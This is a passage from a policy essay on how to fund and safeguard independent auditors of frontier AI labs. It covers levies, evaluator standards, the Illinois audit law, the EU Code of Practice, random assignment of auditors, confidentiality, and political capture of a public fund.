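These figures are invented, but the conclusion that labs could afford much more checking doesn't depend on the exact numbers. If the checks cost five times as much, the proportional levy would still be only 0.5% of revenue. It would be safer to set the budget first and then divide it, as Illinois does with its administrative costs. With a fixed percentage, a fall in the labs' revenue would cut the evaluators' budget, possibly just when the labs were tempted to save money on safety.

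The largest lab would provide 45% of the money, three times the 15% limit for accountants. As in a compulsory insurance pool, the lab would have little power over any particular report, though it could still lobby for a smaller levy.

The example also requires 180 full-time evaluators, a large share of the few hundred that Brundage and colleagues estimate exist worldwide. A levy could raise enough money long before there were enough evaluators to hire.

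### The rules evaluators have written

In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum brought together eight organisations, including METR, Transluce and SecureBio, to agree on common standards. Its AEF-1 standard, which bans payment by result, takes effect mainly through evaluators' contracts with labs. SecureBio, for example, does not let developers redact its results to hide poor performance or unfavourable findings, and it promises to disclose whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions.

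A common standard makes it harder for a lab to portray one evaluator's demands as unreasonable. But the lab can still hire someone who hasn't adopted the standard, and an evaluator that needs the work has to decide whether to insist on it.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) goes further. More than 100 people signed this open letter, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It asks labs to meet five conditions:

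- Evaluators should control what they publish and disclose their conflicts of interest. Labs should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or reward them for particular findings.
- Labs should admit several evaluators with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with each other or with the lab's staff.
- Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms, and speak directly to the lab's board. Labs may redact only to protect certain critical interests, such as security and privacy, and only within a time limit.
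- Labs should not retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators should have funding they can count on even after reporting bad news.
- Evaluators should have the same access as the lab's own senior risk staff, apart from sensitive data belonging to customers and other outsiders.

The letter appeared on 18 September 2026, the same day Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture. Accenture would almost certainly fail the condition on other business, because it develops and sells products with Anthropic. METR would pass that condition, but it receives free tokens, and a lab that never ties tokens to a finding could still stop supplying them. The letter leaves this possibility open, because it calls for funding that continues after unfavorable findings but doesn't recommend a particular way to provide it.

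Some of the signatories run evaluation organisations, which would gain work if every lab had to admit evaluators and would face less competition if consultancies couldn't take part. Their conditions may still be right, and they signed in a personal capacity. But standards for independence also help determine who gets the business, so evaluators shouldn't be the only ones to write them.

Brundage and colleagues, many of whom work for evaluators, want financial ties disclosed, consulting kept separate from auditing, and waiting periods for people who move between labs and audit firms. They also propose a body like the PCAOB to oversee the auditors. If a lab refuses access without a good reason, auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors can. This would make refusal less attractive, at least for a lab that needs the auditor's approval.

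They don't recommend a particular way to pay, because there is so little evidence. Instead they call for urgent research and for progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026.

### The law in Illinois and Europe

The governor of Illinois signed the state's AI safety law on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Starting in 2028, the law will require yearly audits of developers that have more than $500m in annual revenue and train models using more than 10^26 operations. A developer and its auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result.

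The auditor can see unredacted documents. It must list its conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign the report. The lab then publishes a redacted version and must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing a secret.

These terms would prevent the most blatant conflicts, but the lab still chooses and pays its auditor, and can choose another the next year. The law doesn't limit how much of an auditor's income may come from one lab, and it doesn't require rotation or require anyone to repeat part of the audit. It also doesn't define "financial interest". Shares would clearly count, but it is less clear whether a partnership like Accenture's would. Audits must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which might eventually bring in stricter rules from other professions.

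The law could also recreate one of Gujarat's problems. At the $15m assumed above, an audit would cost a developer with $500m in revenue about 3% of that revenue. The developer would be tempted to find a cheaper auditor, who might be able to charge less only by doing less. Skipping the audit would cost at most $1m in fines the first time and $3m for each later violation. Most labs would probably comply to protect their reputations, but the fines alone give them little reason to buy a thorough audit.

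Even a thorough audit would establish only whether the lab has met the law's requirements, which are mainly to write, publish and follow its own safety framework. A lab with a vague framework could pass more easily than one that made precise promises.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also asks for independent evaluation, including after a model's release. Signing is voluntary, but signatories are presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. Brundage and colleagues noted in January 2026 that Meta and Chinese AI companies had not signed. Signatories can skip outside evaluation if they can't find a qualified evaluator. This is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but a lab may avoid outside evaluation because it offers too little money, time or access to attract anyone qualified.

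### Too few evaluators to assign

Gujarat had dozens of certified audit firms that could do roughly the same work. AI has far fewer, and a specialist in deception can't easily do the work of a specialist in biological risks. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, argued that Illinois was requiring audits before agreed methods or a recognised auditing profession existed. Tech Jack Solutions reported the objection and considered it legitimate.

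Random assignment can still help with a small number of evaluators. If four are qualified and one of them is lenient, a lab that chooses for itself can hire the lenient one every time, while a lottery gives it only a one-in-four chance of getting that evaluator. More importantly, the lenient evaluator gets no more work than the others, so it gains nothing from a reputation for leniency. If only one organisation is qualified, a lottery does nothing, and the safeguards have to be a fixed contract and a second team that repeats some of the tests.

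Gujarat drew its second team from engineering colleges that normally audited a different class of plants, so the colleges didn't compete with the firms they were checking. Government institutes could do the same for AI, because they have the necessary skills and no reason to want a private evaluator's contracts.

Strict rules on shareholdings and past employment make the shortage worse. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent lab employees do narrow technical tasks under an independent lead auditor. Large professional firms could also partner with specialists. Assignments should probably last several years, because it takes a long time to learn how a lab works. Duflo and colleagues suggest the same for financial auditors, who need time to learn a client's books.

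### Protecting secrets

A lab may reasonably object to an evaluator who was chosen by lottery and could be assigned to its main competitor next. But a veto would in effect give the lab back the power to choose, since it could reject one evaluator after another. A better rule would let the lab object only for stated reasons, such as a security risk or a conflict of interest, and let the fund rule on the objection.

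Illinois lets labs restrict note-taking and copying and require auditors to read sensitive material at the lab. Companies considering a merger similarly show confidential documents to a "clean team" whose members take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. These methods protect secrets without giving the lab control over the findings, though an auditor who can't take notes will find it harder to defend a disputed conclusion.

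When evaluators test a model through the lab's own service, the lab can see their questions and could later train the model to answer them. To avoid this, the research institute AVERI, the nonprofit OpenMined and Google tried a "double blind" test in 2026. AVERI tested Google's Gemini model on questions that Google couldn't see, without receiving the model itself, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). They used hardware that can prove which approved software it is running, but AVERI still had to trust Google for some parts of the process.

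This method could make random assignment much easier for standard tests, because a lab would have less to fear from an unfamiliar evaluator. It wouldn't help evaluators who need to interview staff or read internal records, as METR did at Anthropic.

### Politicians in place of clients

A public fund would free evaluators from the labs but make them depend on whoever controls the fund. A government could cut the fund's budget after an embarrassing report, or appoint managers who favour the country's own labs. American policy can change quickly, as it did when the government dropped most of its plans to use cloud providers as overseers.

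A levy fixed in law is harder to cut than a yearly grant, although a new law can abolish it. A board with a majority from outside government and industry, like the one in the Franken amendment on credit ratings, would be another partial safeguard. The public might still mistake a favourable report for the government's own opinion, which would be awkward if a model that passed later caused harm.

Gujarat's software limits political influence more directly because it assigns auditors at random, so officials can't pick a friendly one. Someone still has to decide which auditors are qualified, set their fees and act on their findings. A government that wanted fewer adverse findings could keep the random assignment but make it harder for strict evaluators to qualify.
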